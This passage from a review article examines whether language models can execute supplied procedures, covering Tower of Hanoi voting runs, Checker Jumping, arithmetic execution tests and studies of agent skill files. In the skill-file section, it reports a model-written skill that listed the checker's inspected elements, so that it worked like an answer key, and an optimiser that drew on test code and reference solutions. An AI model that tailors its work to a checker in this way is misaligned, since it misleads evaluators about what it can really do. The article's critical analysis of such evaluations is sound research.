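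Song and colleagues' other results have problems, however. They report that DeepSeek-R1's programs solved River Crossing in four attempts out of five with 7, 9, 11 and 13 pairs, and say that they kept the original boat sizes. Those puzzles have no solution, so either the boat was larger than they say or their checker accepted wrong answers. It is also odd that no program solved Checker Jumping with even three checkers of each colour, because the pieces have only 140 possible arrangements and a simple search would find the answer. Their Hanoi result is easier to believe, because programming the solution is a common beginner's exercise and Lawsen got a similar result with other models.

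Khan and colleagues argue more generally that the models failed for lack of tools. Their own tests used River Crossing. Without tools, o4-mini sometimes called solvable puzzles "logically impossible". With Python, it solved a version with 20 pairs after a simulation showed that its first plan was wrong. GPT-4o, also with Python, ran a faulty plan on the same puzzle without detecting the mistake.

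The examples show that models differ in how well they use tools, but the examples come from a few conversations and include no Hanoi puzzles. Tools would help with the Tower of Hanoi. A score obtained with them measures the model and the computer together, whereas Shojaee and colleagues wanted to know what the model could execute alone.

### Supplying a simpler procedure

The recursive method is elegant, but it is awkward to follow by hand. Someone in the middle of an eight-disk solution may have several unfinished stacks to remember, and the method does not directly give the next move from the position on the pegs. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, supplied a different procedure, which produces the same moves:

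- On every odd-numbered move, move the smallest disk one place along a fixed cycle of pegs. The cycle is first, third, second if the number of disks is odd, and first, second, third if it is even.
- On every even-numbered move, make the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk where it is.

This procedure needs only the current position, the number of disks and the number of moves already made. The harness gave the model that information and called it once for each move. The researchers had o4-mini, at low reasoning effort, try every step 25 times. On puzzles of up to 12 disks, it got at most two of the 25 attempts wrong on any step, an error rate of 8%.

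Such a rate would still ruin most long solutions, but a majority vote over several answers at each step can remove most errors. Another team used this kind of voting to complete all 1,048,575 moves of a 20-disk puzzle.

For Checker Jumping, Pushkin and Abbé supplied a strategy instead of a search. The model can make any legal move that does not create one of three losing patterns, such as a gap followed by two red checkers that have not yet reached their final places. With this rule and one call per move, o4-mini solved the puzzle with 11 checkers of each colour in 14% of attempts, and in 76% with voting. That solution takes 143 moves, whereas the models of 2025 had failed at 24 moves.

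At 13 checkers of each colour, neither version worked. Most errors came from a few hard steps where o4-mini left out a checker while copying a long row of identical ones. On some of these steps it was wrong more than half the time, so voting usually selected a wrong answer. This pattern also violates the compounding formula's assumption that errors are independent and equally likely at every step.

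Pushkin and Abbé handled the hard steps by having the model predict eight moves at a time whenever its answers disagreed. The harness collected predictions from both the current position and the one before it, then took a vote. This raised o4-mini to 76% at 13 checkers of each colour. GPT-5.2 reached 80% at 17 checkers of each colour, where the solution takes 323 moves, but used about 43 million tokens per attempt. Every condition included the strategy, so the experiment does not show how much the strategy, the harness and newer models each contributed to the improvement.

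The evidence that a different algorithm can help comes from *Improving Reachability on Reasoning Puzzles*, a 2026 workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR. The paper treats a puzzle as a network of positions through which the solver must find a path. A general search works on any such network but needs a lot of memory and often recursion. Many puzzles also have a simple rule specific to them, and the paper proves that small transformers can express some of these rules more easily than a general search. When the prompt included such a rule, accuracy improved substantially and collapsed only at larger puzzle sizes.

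This contradicts any general claim that supplied algorithms do not help reasoning models. But it fits the results of Shojaee and colleagues, because their Checker Jumping prompt contained a general search and their Hanoi prompt contained a recursion the models already knew.

A supplied search sometimes helps, however. *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models* (Schepanowski and Ling, 2025) tested models on the 8-puzzle, in which the player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three frame until they are in order. With only the rules, GPT-5-Thinking solved 8% of 50 puzzles. It solved 22% with ordinary worked examples, and 30% with three examples of a search that, unlike blind backtracking, favours moves that bring tiles closer to their places. The same search examples lowered the score of GPT-5-mini, a weaker model.

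Schepanowski and Ling also gave models a list of legal moves and had them choose one at a time, for up to 50 moves. No model solved any puzzle this way. As in Su and colleagues' Hanoi experiment, seeing the current position and the legal moves did not help models that had no good way to choose among them.

### Models of 2026

Some newer models do well on related puzzles without a supplied algorithm. *How Large Reasoning Models Solve Problems* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, two OpenAI models with downloadable weights, got about 95% right on a task adapted from the Tower of Hanoi when they reasoned at length. Because the task was adapted, this score doesn't correspond to a number of disks in the original puzzle.

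Pushkin and Abbé tested newer models on the original puzzles, but always with the strategy in the prompt. A direct update of the 2025 experiment would test current models on 7 to 12 disks without an algorithm, with the algorithm, and with the simpler alternating rule. If a model solved every size without help, an algorithm could not raise its score, so the lack of a gain would no longer suggest trouble with execution.

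## A million correct moves, and tests that measure execution alone

Researchers at the technology company Cognizant and the University of Texas at Austin used voting to solve the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. In November 2025, they reported that their system, MAKER, had made all 1,048,575 moves without an error, although it ran on gpt-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering. They wrote the strategy into every prompt because they wanted to study execution alone (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*).

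### One call per move

Each call to the model covered a single move. The prompt gave the rules, a solved example with three disks, the current position (the disks on each peg, from bottom to top), the previous move, and the strategy. The strategy was the even-disk version of the alternating rule that Pushkin and Abbé also supplied. The model could use the previous move to work out whether it was time to move the smallest disk.

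The model had to return the next move and the resulting position. At step 950,202, for example, the previous move had taken disk 2 to the second peg. The model noted that this was not the smallest disk, moved disk 1 from the first peg to the second, and wrote out the new position, using 256 tokens. The harness copied the move and the new position into the next prompt and left out everything earlier.

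The model could not have succeeded by imitating the three-disk example, in which the smallest disk circulates the other way.

MAKER's strategy leaves the model nothing to plan, since the position and the previous move determine the next move. Making one move at a time alone does not explain MAKER's success, because the models that Su and colleagues tested also made one move at a time, without an algorithm, and failed on much smaller puzzles.

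The short prompts probably helped too. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote whole solutions in one answer, it made its first mistake earlier on larger puzzles. The error rate in MAKER's one-move calls stayed about the same when Meyerson and colleagues added disks.

### Voting until one answer leads by three

Even a small error rate would have ruined the run. If the model got each move right 99.8% of the time, the chance of 1,048,575 correct moves in a row would be about 2 in 10⁹¹².

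MAKER therefore asked for each move several times and accepted an answer only when it had *k* more votes than any other. Two replies counted as votes for the same answer if both the move and the new position matched. Meyerson and colleagues set *k* to 3, so every move needed at least three replies and the whole run took more than three million.

If each reply is right with probability *p* and the task has *s* steps, the chance that every vote goes the right way is

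*p*_full = (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ)⁻ˢ.

To see why, suppose that every wrong reply gives the same wrong answer. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence that ends with the right answer three ahead produces an equally long sequence that ends with the wrong answer three ahead. The original sequence has three more right votes than wrong ones, so it is (*p*/(1 − *p*))³ times as likely as the swapped one. This ratio is the same for every pair, so the right answer wins the vote with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³). The system has to win *s* votes, so this probability is raised to the power *s*.

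With *p* = 0.998, (1 − *p*)/*p* is about 0.002. Its cube, about 8 in a billion, is roughly the chance of a wrong decision on one move. Over 1,048,575 moves, the chance of no wrong decisions is 99.2%.

The chance of success depends heavily on the size of the lead. At 99.8% accuracy, a lead of two would give a 1.5% chance. At 99% accuracy, a lead of three would give a 34% chance, and a lead of four would give 99%. But the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. At 99.8% accuracy, a lead of four would give a 98% chance of completing a task a thousand times as long.

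Limiting each call to one move also makes voting affordable. If a call covered many moves, two replies would have to agree on all of them to count as the same vote. Meyerson and colleagues calculate that the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of moves per call.

The formula treats errors as independent, and voting fails if the replies to one prompt tend to contain the same mistake. To reduce this risk, the harness discarded replies that were longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format (for instance, with a disk missing from the new position) and asked again. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with on the order of 1 in 1,000 for shorter ones. In one long reply, at step 539,011, the model treated disk 2 as movable although disk 1 lay on top of it, so it found three legal moves instead of one and went in circles until it reached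 the output limit.

Discarding badly formatted replies worked better than using a program to repair them. When the researchers analysed the first two votes on every move, they found more moves where both votes were wrong with repair than with discarding.

Some shared mistakes remained. Step 10,241 needed 18 votes, far more than any other. In the wrong replies, the model read the list for one peg from the wrong end, so it mistook disk 14 for the top disk, which was disk 2. But these replies gave two different versions of the new position, which split their votes, and the right answer eventually won.

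### Who did what

People wrote the strategy, decided that one move would be one step, and chose the model, the required lead and the limit on reply length. They based these choices on error rates measured on a sample of steps. Measuring them was easy because the strategy determines the right answer to every step in advance.

The harness supplied the memory and the error correction, and it stopped the run after a fixed number of steps. Unlike the program in Su and colleagues' experiment, it did not check whether moves were legal.

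The model applied a two-part rule to one position at a time. It had to find the top disk on each peg, compare disks, and copy a list of 20 numbers without dropping any. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a short program could do the same. They chose the puzzle to test how many steps a system built from language models can carry out, and a million steps without an error is strong evidence on that question.

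They distinguish *insight* (ideas, plans and strategies) from *execution*, and say that supplying the strategy isolates execution. They also report that models most often suggest this same strategy when nobody gives them one, so the human contribution may have been easy to replace. A model that wrote down the strategy would probably be recalling a well-known solution, which would count as selection rather than discovery.

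A model could still select the wrong strategy. The recursive method would be much harder to follow from a single position, and the rule for an odd number of disks would take all 20 to the wrong peg. The million-move run began with a suitable strategy in the prompt, so it does not show how often a model would have chosen one.

Cognizant (2025) described the result more broadly, presenting the research as exploring whether the problem lies in how models' work is structured rather than in how they think. In its *ai research update december*, the company called MAKER the first system to complete "a million-step reasoning task with zero errors". "Execution task" would be more accurate, and Meyerson and colleagues leave aside whether the models reason.

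### Leaving the decomposition to the model

In a preliminary test on multiplication, Meyerson and colleagues did not supply a method. They used gpt-4.1-mini both to propose ways to split a problem into two simpler ones and combine the answers, and to vote on these proposals. The harness repeated the splitting up to a fixed depth, then had the model solve the smallest problems and combine the results, with a vote at each stage.

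Accuracy rose as the researchers required more votes. It reached 100% for two five-digit numbers and 95% for two six-digit numbers.

Here, people supplied a general scheme of splitting, solving, combining and voting, and the model worked out how to apply it to multiplication, which is more than it did in the Tower of Hanoi. But long multiplication is a standard school method that already splits the problem into smaller products and sums, so the test provides little evidence about whether a model could find a decomposition for an unfamiliar task.

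### Why execution tests cause less dispute

Other researchers have built tests in which the prompt contains the procedure. The results are easier to interpret than those of the 2025 Hanoi experiment, where the meaning of the scores depended on whether the models already knew the algorithm. Most execution tests generate a new procedure for each example, so the model cannot have memorised it.

Because the prompt supplies the procedure, nobody can blame a failure on the lack of a method or take a success as evidence that the model discovered one. The researchers claim only that the model can or cannot carry out the given steps, which is all they asked it to do. People can still disagree about whether the instructions were clear and the scoring was fair.

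### Keeping a running total

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model received one or more words and had to add their numbers to a running total. The words were the plan, because they specified what to look up and in what order, and the dictionary supplied the knowledge.

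In the sample prompt, "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, so the first answer is 57. The next two words are "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), which bring the total to −39.

With one word per turn and no written reasoning, all but the two smallest of the seven Qwen and Gemma models tested were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. The models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers alone and at adding pairs of numbers alone, but they had difficulty doing both while keeping track of the total.

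Stechly and colleagues had taken a similar gap in nested arithmetic as a sign that GPT-4-Turbo had not learned the algorithm. The running-total task had no algorithm to find, so the gap alone is not evidence that a model lacks one.

Accuracy per turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after 100 turns when the history was correct, but errors in the history lowered their accuracy too.

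Sinha and colleagues call this *self-conditioning*. It resembles the effect that Jojic and colleagues found with long runs of true statements.

Telling models to check their earlier answers did not reliably help, but removing old turns from the prompt did. MAKER cuts the history as far as possible, giving each call only one position and one move. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were not affected by earlier errors, perhaps because their training rewarded correct results, or because the harness removed their earlier reasoning from the history.

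Voting helped much less than in MAKER. Gemma 3 12B improved only slightly with a majority vote at each turn, and did much better when it used a similar number of tokens to reason. One likely reason is that Gemma had to answer at once, whereas MAKER's model could work through each move in writing before answering, and voting is of little use when the individual answers are often wrong.

The researchers also measured how many words a model could process in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two very large models, could not process more than six. With reasoning, GPT-5 processed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120.

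Small differences in reliability can produce such large gaps. If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, it can complete about ln 0.5 / ln *p* steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

A network could in theory add many numbers in a list at once instead of working through them in order. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the single-turn test with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which are harder to compute in parallel. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but they again did much better with it.

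### Following arbitrary rules

The running-total task uses the same operation at every step, but Samiei, Mansouri and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Illusion of Procedural Reasoning*, tested whether models could find the right rule in a list. Their task is a *finite-state machine*, which is always in one of a fixed set of states and changes state according to rules. A typical rule moves the machine from "cat" to "desk" when the action is "red". The words are unrelated, so the model can't guess the next state from their meanings. The model receives one action per turn and must report the new state.

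The best of the Qwen models, which had 235 billion parameters, stayed on the correct path in only about half of the tasks with four states and five actions.

Samiei and colleagues then compared two machines with 80 rules each. One had 2 states and 40 actions, and the other had 40 states and 2 actions. After 50 steps, Gemini 2.5 Flash was correct about 50% of the time on the first machine and 100% on the second. They suggest that the first was harder because the model had to pick from 40 similar rules for the same state, rather than from two.

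Accuracy also collapsed when each turn contained two actions and the model had to answer immediately, but it recovered substantially when the model could write down the state between actions. This result supports the claim that models need somewhere to record intermediate results, which is narrower than Samiei and colleagues' conclusion that models only imitate the execution of procedures.

### Checking every step

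Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, checked the intermediate values as well as the final answer. Each of their problems consists of two numbers and a list of arithmetic steps. The example in their prompt starts with S1 = 5 and S2 = 8:

| Step | Correct value |
|---|---|
| S3 = S1 + S2 | 13 |
| S4 = S2 × S3 | 104 |
| S5 = S4 / S2 | 13 |
| S6 = S5 − S2 | 5 |
| S7 = S2 × S6 | 40 |

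Panda and colleagues tested 15 models with downloadable weights on 55,000 procedures. For each procedure, the model had to return the last value. Average accuracy fell from 63% on procedures with 5 steps to 20% on those with 95.

If errors had compounded at a constant rate from 63%, accuracy would have been almost zero at 95 steps. The actual average is higher because it combines very different models and problems. Across the whole test, Mistral 7B scored 1.5% and gpt-oss-120b 60%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 57% overall but 97% on some of the easier procedures.

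Accuracy also fell when steps used older results. In the easiest version, each step could use only the previous result and S2. In the hardest, it could use any of the last seven results. Panda and colleagues report an average drop of about 24 percentage points between the two. For the ten models that usually showed their working, the drop was smaller, from 32% to 22%.

On average, the same ten models completed 89% of the steps in 5-step procedures before their first error, and 28% in 95-step ones. Arithmetic slips were the most common first error. But the share of first errors that came from losing track, such as using the wrong earlier value or skipping a step, rose from 22.5% to 36.3% as procedures got longer.

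Seven of the ten models made a wrong step but still gave the right final answer in 12% to 20% of cases. Some of these steps were only slightly wrong. When the researchers allowed an error of 1% instead of 0.1%, the share of steps that Magistral Small completed before its first error rose from 52% to 85%.

Some failures were not failures to follow steps. At 95 steps, 43% of the wrong results were missing or unreadable answers, partly because the prompt asked for all the intermediate steps but also for an output containing only the final answer. In most cases, gpt-oss-120b showed no intermediate values. One wrong answer that Panda and colleagues print, from Olmo 3 7B, is 42, the number used in the prompt to illustrate the answer format.

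The arithmetic was also sometimes hard, because repeated multiplication produced numbers as large as 10¹⁹⁰. But even when every value stayed below 100, accuracy fell from 60% on the shortest procedures to 34% on the longest, so large numbers explain only part of the decline. Panda and colleagues did not test the leading commercial models, and their averages are a poor guide to how those models would perform.

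### Moves that voting cannot fix

Voting fails on moves that a model usually gets wrong, as o4-mini did with some long rows in Checker Jumping. If a model is right 40% of the time and makes the same mistake the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes gives the right answer 23% of the time.

GPT-5.2's results also depended on whether the solution passed through a position that it usually got wrong. When Pushkin and Abbé called the model once for each move and required a lead of three votes, it solved 20% of puzzles with 13 checkers of each colour, 100% with 14, none with 15, 96% with 16 and none with 17. The number of moves rises steadily with the number of checkers, so a constant error rate per move cannot explain this pattern.

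Separate tests confirmed that copying was o4-mini's main problem. With 32 votes per step, it was about as accurate when it had to choose a move and write down the resulting row as when it was given the move and only had to write down the row. In the Tower of Hanoi, by contrast, most errors were wrong moves.

Pushkin and Abbé suggest that copying is easier in the Tower of Hanoi because every disk has its own number, whereas checkers of the same colour look alike. They propose numbering the checkers but leave this for future work. If numbering helped, part of the difficulty would come from the notation people chose for the prompt.

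On larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when the harness let it make as many moves as it wanted in each call than when it was limited to one. It could then reach a difficult position after several easier moves instead of starting the call there.

LEAD, which predicts eight moves at a time, takes advantage of this. On the hardest move with 15 checkers of each colour, GPT-5.2 was right 50% of the time when it started from that position, 74% when it started one move earlier, and every time when it started two moves earlier. Without the predictions that start from the previous position, o4-mini's success rate with 13 checkers of each colour fell from 76% to zero.

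LEAD makes a wrong move less likely, but it cannot undo one. The harness discards any prediction that conflicts with the moves already made, so after a wrong move it would reject the correct alternative. Using several models might prevent some of these errors, because the models that Pushkin and Abbé tested mostly had trouble with different positions.

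## Skill files: procedures written by people and by models

The rules for the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping fit in a few lines, and researchers wrote them for particular experiments. *Skill files* supply procedures for everyday work. A skill is a folder with a written procedure for one kind of task, such as filling in forms or analysing river data, often with examples, reference documents and code. An *agent*, a model whose harness lets it run commands and edit files over many steps, can load the folder when it needs to do such a task. Models can also write skills, so researchers can compare a person's procedure with a model's on the same task.

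### How an agent uses a skill

Every skill folder contains a file named SKILL.md, which has a name, a short description and instructions. The agent first loads only the names and descriptions of the installed skills. If a skill looks useful, the agent loads its instructions and opens any other files in the folder as needed.

In *SoK*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) define a skill by four parts: a condition for when it applies, a policy that determines the actions, a condition for when to stop, and an interface for calling it. These parts help a model select a skill, carry it out and stop, but whoever writes the skill has to discover the procedure.

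In *SkillsBench*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) counted about two million skills in online collections, probably including some duplicates. Most of the skills they could download were a single SKILL.md file, so the typical skill is a page or two of instructions.

### SkillsBench

SkillsBench is a set of tasks for measuring how much skills help. The June 2026 version has 87 tasks from eight fields, including cybersecurity, finance and natural science. Li and colleagues estimate that most would take a specialist one to four hours. The agent works in a sealed copy of a computer system containing the instructions and data. A program then checks the result, and the agent passes only if every check succeeds.

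Each task comes with curated skills, which people wrote or chose for it. These skills are supposed to teach a method for a whole class of problems. Li and colleagues rejected skills that contained the task's filenames, special numbers or expected outputs. The task instructions don't specify which skills to use.

The researchers ran 18 combinations of model and harness, with three attempts at each task. The average pass rate was 33.9% without skills and 50.5% with curated skills. Every combination improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 percentage points.

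The average gain of 16.6 points comes from selected tasks and skills, so it does not estimate the effect of skills on ordinary work. Contributors had to submit tasks that were significantly easier with skills, and reviewers rejected tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Li and colleagues also chose skills from the top quarter by their own quality score.

Some of the gain may come from information about the answer rather than from a method. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) criticise a task about finding flood days at river-monitoring stations, arguing that its three skills together almost spelled out the solution. The skills named the service to call, gave the address of the flood thresholds and included code for counting the days.

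Li and colleagues' own analysis partly supports this criticism. In the ten tasks with the largest gains, successful skills often gave the exact file format that the checker inspects, or a property that it tests. An agent can't always infer such details from the task, however good its method. But other skills supplied real expertise. One skill for estimating flood risk named the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses and explained how to fit it, and the pass rate rose from 1.9% to 68.5%.

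### What the score without skills adds

With curated skills, GLM 5.1 passed 58.4% of attempts and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 54.1% in the same harness. Without skills, Claude Opus 4.8 led by 45.7% to 32.7%. The skills raised GLM 5.1's pass rate by 25.7 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.8's by 8.4. An evaluator who saw only the scores with skills would rank GLM 5.1 higher and miss that Claude Opus 4.8 did better without them.

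Jojic and colleagues warned against comparing models that get different prompts. Here both models got the same skill files, but their ranking still depended on whether they had the files. Someone with good skill files for a job might reasonably prefer GLM 5.1, and someone without any might prefer Claude Opus 4.8.

Running each task with and without skills also reveals harm that an average hides. Skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks, though never by more than 7.4 points. Without the unaided scores, this harm would have looked like task difficulty. In an exam-scheduling task, agents followed a generic recipe instead of the better approach they took without the skill. Other skills led agents to do heavy calculations that the task didn't need, or to use tools they couldn't debug.

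### Skills that models write for themselves

In a third condition, Li and colleagues replaced the curated skills with skills that the model had written. They tested this condition on three combinations of model and harness. The table gives pass rates in per cent, with the change from the score without skills in brackets.

| Model and harness | No skill | Self-written | Curated |
|---|---|---|---|
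| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Code | 43.0 | 34.9 (−8.1) | 61.2 (+18.2) |
| GPT-5.5, Codex | 46.8 | 35.5 (−11.3) | 66.5 (+19.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini CLI | 36.0 | 24.5 (−11.5) | 60.8 (+24.8) |

In an earlier version of SkillsBench, from February 2026, Jiang and colleagues report that curated skills raised scores by 16.2 points on average and self-written ones lowered them by 1.3. The two versions used different models and tasks, and they seem to have used different methods to produce the self-written skills. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier method as a single call that turned the task's instructions into a skill. The larger loss in the June version is therefore not evidence that models have become worse at writing skill files.

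In June, the work took two sessions. In the first, an agent could read the task, its files and an Anthropic guide to writing skills. The agent's prompt included instructions to produce a reusable skill and the line "Do not solve the task directly." In the second, a fresh agent attempted the task with only the new skill.

This gave the model a poor chance to discover a procedure, because the prompt discouraged it from trying its method and nobody told it whether its skill had led to a pass. An agent without a skill can at least try a method, look at the result and change course, so the score without skills better measures whether a model can find a method and carry it out.

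Li and colleagues examined twelve runs, chosen for extreme differences between conditions, to find out what had gone wrong. They describe several problems:

- **Unused skills.** With Codex and Gemini CLI, most of the agents they examined never opened or mentioned the self-written skill.
- **Lost working time.** In Claude Code, both sessions ran within one attempt. On a task about exporting a 3D scene, the author produced a correct export in a temporary folder, but the attempt ended while it was still writing the skill.
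- **Confident mistakes.** For a 3D scan, a self-written skill insisted that the measurements were in millimetres. The agent followed it and got a mass that was wrong by a factor of 1,000. The curated skill warned against this very assumption, though Li and colleagues later changed the checker to accept the millimetre reading too.
- **Leaked answers.** The clearest success came on a web page with a shifting layout. The author had listed the faulty components and the page elements that the checker inspects, so the skill was closer to an answer key than to a general procedure.

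These problems don't fully explain the results. An agent that ignores a skill should do about as well as one that has none, so ignoring the skills can explain why they didn't help GPT-5.5, but not why its score fell by 11.3 points. Missing runs can't explain the drop either, because only 3 of GPT-5.5's 261 runs were missing. The experiment is good evidence that this way of producing skills doesn't work, but weak evidence about whether models can discover procedures.

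### Learning a skill from practice tasks

Models write much better skills when they can practise and find out what went wrong. In SkillEvolver, the model practises on a variant of each SkillsBench task. The variant keeps the format of the expected output and the tests, but has different data and filenames, and sometimes a different subject. SkillEvolver holds back the original task for the final test.

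Four agents attempt the variant, each with a different strategy. The optimiser, also an agent, compares the runs that passed with those that failed and writes a skill from the differences. Another agent, which has not seen the optimiser's reasoning, checks the skill for details that fit only the practice data. Four new agents then try the variant with the skill, and the optimiser revises the skill.

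Zhang and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.6 had a pass rate of 56.9% on 83 SkillsBench tasks, compared with 43.6% with curated skills and 29.9% without skills. After only one round of practice, the pass rate was 48.2%.

If the runs left a question open, the optimiser could also read the variant's test code, and then the reference solution if the tests didn't answer it. This access was not enough by itself, since an automated version of Anthropic's skill-writing guide could also read the tests and solutions, but its skills scored only 33.9%. That version relied on other agents to grade its trial runs, whereas SkillEvolver used the real checker.

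Practice on one variant of a task can also produce a rule that fails on another. For a task that involved filling in a California court form, the practice form was a medical questionnaire. The resulting skill included a rule to leave a field empty if the case description didn't mention it. That rule suits the questionnaire, but the court form has boxes that must be ticked "no" by default. Agents passed all four attempts without a skill and failed all five with it. A second round of practice on the same questionnaire only reinforced the rule.

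### Skill∞ and its feedback

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, October 2026) reported a higher score than curated skills achieved. It used the practice variants from SkillEvolver and tested the skills on the same 83 tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna as both optimiser and agent. The optimiser starts from a generic skill with no advice about the task and may create up to four revised versions.

The optimiser follows a skill of its own, which explains how to improve skills. Before the main experiment, Tao and colleagues had the optimiser improve this skill by using it on several practice problems. One change was a stricter rule for accepting a revision that scores no better than the previous version. The table gives pass rates over five attempts per task.

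| Source of the skill | Pass rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Self-written, without practice | 42.9 |
| No skill | 45.5 |
| Automated version of Anthropic's guide | 48.0 |
| SkillEvolver | 54.5 |
| Skill∞ with its original instructions | 55.9 |
| Curated by people | 56.4 |
| Skill∞ with its improved instructions | 60.7 |

Most of Skill∞'s overall 4.3-point lead over curated skills comes from the five mathematics tasks, where it scored 92.0% and curated skills scored 40.0%. Without those tasks, the lead would shrink to about 1.3 points. Curated skills did better in cybersecurity, natural science and finance.

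Whether the model discovered the procedures depends on what the optimiser could see. The optimiser received full records of the practice runs, the checker's results, and a validation-set score for each revised skill. It could also read the source code of the tests and the reference solutions, and was instructed to use both.

Tao and colleagues give an example from a task in which an agent must export the parts of a 3D scene. The agent had exported the parts correctly but combined them wrongly. When it proposed a better skill, the optimiser cited the "supplied ground-truth generator", the program that produces the correct output. This program assigns parts to their nearest named groups and converts them to the whole scene's coordinates before combining them. The optimiser wrote both rules into the skill and added a script that applies them. Agents then passed all five test attempts, whereas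 they had failed all five with the generic skill.

In this case the optimiser could read the central rules in a program that already followed them, so it did not discover them. It still had to work out which part of that program explained the failure, state the rules in general terms and write code that would work on a different scene. This work is useful and harder than following a finished procedure, but people had supplied the tests and the worked solutions.

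The comparison with curated skills is therefore uneven. Curated skills were supposed to cover a class of problems rather than one task, while the optimiser practised on a task closely related to the test task, with tests in the same format. The 60.7% is good evidence that a model can turn detailed feedback into a procedure that works on new data. To measure discovery, researchers would have to run the same optimiser with only the task and a pass or fail for each attempt.

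The optimiser replaced human expertise better on some groups of tasks than on others. On 13 tasks, agents never passed without a skill but passed at least 40% of the time with a curated one. Skill∞ reached a pass rate of 29.2% on these, about half the 58.5% achieved with curated skills. On another 19 tasks, which agents never passed with curated skills or with no skills, Skill∞ reached 30.5%. Both comparisons are somewhat biased, because Tao and colleagues sorted the tasks by how well the curated skills had done. Still, the second result shows that the optimiser did more than reproduce the curated skills.

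### Finding and choosing a skill

SkillsBench gives the agent a few skills suited to the task. In practice, an agent may have to choose among many skills or search for one. Liu and colleagues made the choice harder in stages, using 84 SkillsBench tasks and about 34,000 public skills. The table gives pass rates in per cent.

| Skills available to the agent | Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5 397B |
|---|---|---|
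| Curated, with an instruction to load them all | 55.4 | 41.2 |
| Curated, agent decides | 51.2 | 31.6 |
| Curated, mixed with irrelevant ones | 43.5 | 33.7 |
| Found by searching, curated ones included | 40.1 | 26.7 |
| Found by searching, curated ones removed | 38.4 | 19.7 |
| None | 35.4 | 20.5 |

For Claude, the benefit of skills fell from 20 points to 3. The curated skills were available in each of the top three rows, so the losses there come from selection. When Claude chose which skills to load, it loaded all the curated ones in only 49% of runs, and in 31% when irrelevant skills were mixed in. Searching was a further problem because the top five results contained only about two thirds of the curated skills on average.

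Li and colleagues concluded that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck, but their agents were given only the skills for the task at hand. Loading a skill also doesn't guarantee that the agent will use it well. Kimi K2.5 opened at least one curated skill in 86% of runs, and an instruction to load them all barely changed its score (38.5% against 38.9%).

Liu and colleagues then let the agent attempt the task, judge its own result without access to the checker, and rewrite the skills it had found before starting again. Claude's score rose from 40.1% to 48.2% when the collection included the curated skills, but went from 38.4% to 37.9% when it didn't. The model could combine and improve relevant procedures, but when they were missing, it didn't produce a substitute through its own exploration. The optimisers in SkillEvolver and Skill∞ did much better from a weak start, probably in part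 because they had the checker's results and the reference solutions.

### Choosing a way to plan

Selection is also difficult when there are only four options. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had models choose one of these ways to plan each task:

- **Predefined:** write a complete plan and follow it without changes.
- **Sequential:** take one step at a time and revise the rest of the plan.
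- **Hierarchical:** divide the task into subgoals and give them to separate workers.
- **Search:** carry out several plans and have a judge pick the best result.

In one condition, the model wrote a plan of the chosen kind and then worked in an ordinary loop, deciding on each action as it went. In another, a harness enforced the chosen way of planning. The researchers also ran every task with each of the four ways of planning, which gave them a separate score for each.

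On simulated household tasks, DeepSeek-V4 succeeded 48.0% of the time in the ordinary loop, 72.1% when the harness enforced the model's choice among four options, and 91.8% when the harness always used search. Picking one of the four at random for each task would have given about 74%, so the model's choices were no better than random ones. On a set of web-browsing tasks, the model's choices led to 46.0%, random ones would have given about 47%, and search alone gave 58.0%.

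Oota and colleagues write that models did worse in every case when they chose how to plan than when they used the best single way of planning. Their results contain one exception, Gemma 4 26B, which scored 43.2% on the web tasks with its own choices and 37.8% with the best single way.

Search has an advantage because it makes several attempts at each task. With three retries, the best single planning method did about as well as a perfect choice among the four methods for each task, so matching the method to the task mattered little. The models' mistake was failing to recognise which method worked best overall, and they had only the task description to go on. With a few examples of tasks paired with planning methods, DeepSeek-V4 improved from 72.1% to 79.3% on the household tasks.

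The models also often failed to follow their own plans. In the ordinary loop, across three of the four sets of tasks, they carried out the planned steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model. These figures are rough because the program that compared plans with actions agreed only weakly with human judges, who agreed just as weakly with each other.

Training can improve selection. In *AlgoPilot*, Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to choose between reasoning in words, writing code and using one of three kinds of specialised solver. Other trained models then explained how to set up the problem for the chosen method. With this help, the average score of the small model Qwen3-8B across 13 sets of problems rose from 38.4% to 72.9%. The training data recorded which methods had worked on similar problems, so the selector was trained on the kind of evidence that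 Oota and colleagues' models lacked. Only part of the gain comes from better selection, because the setup advice and the solvers also contributed.

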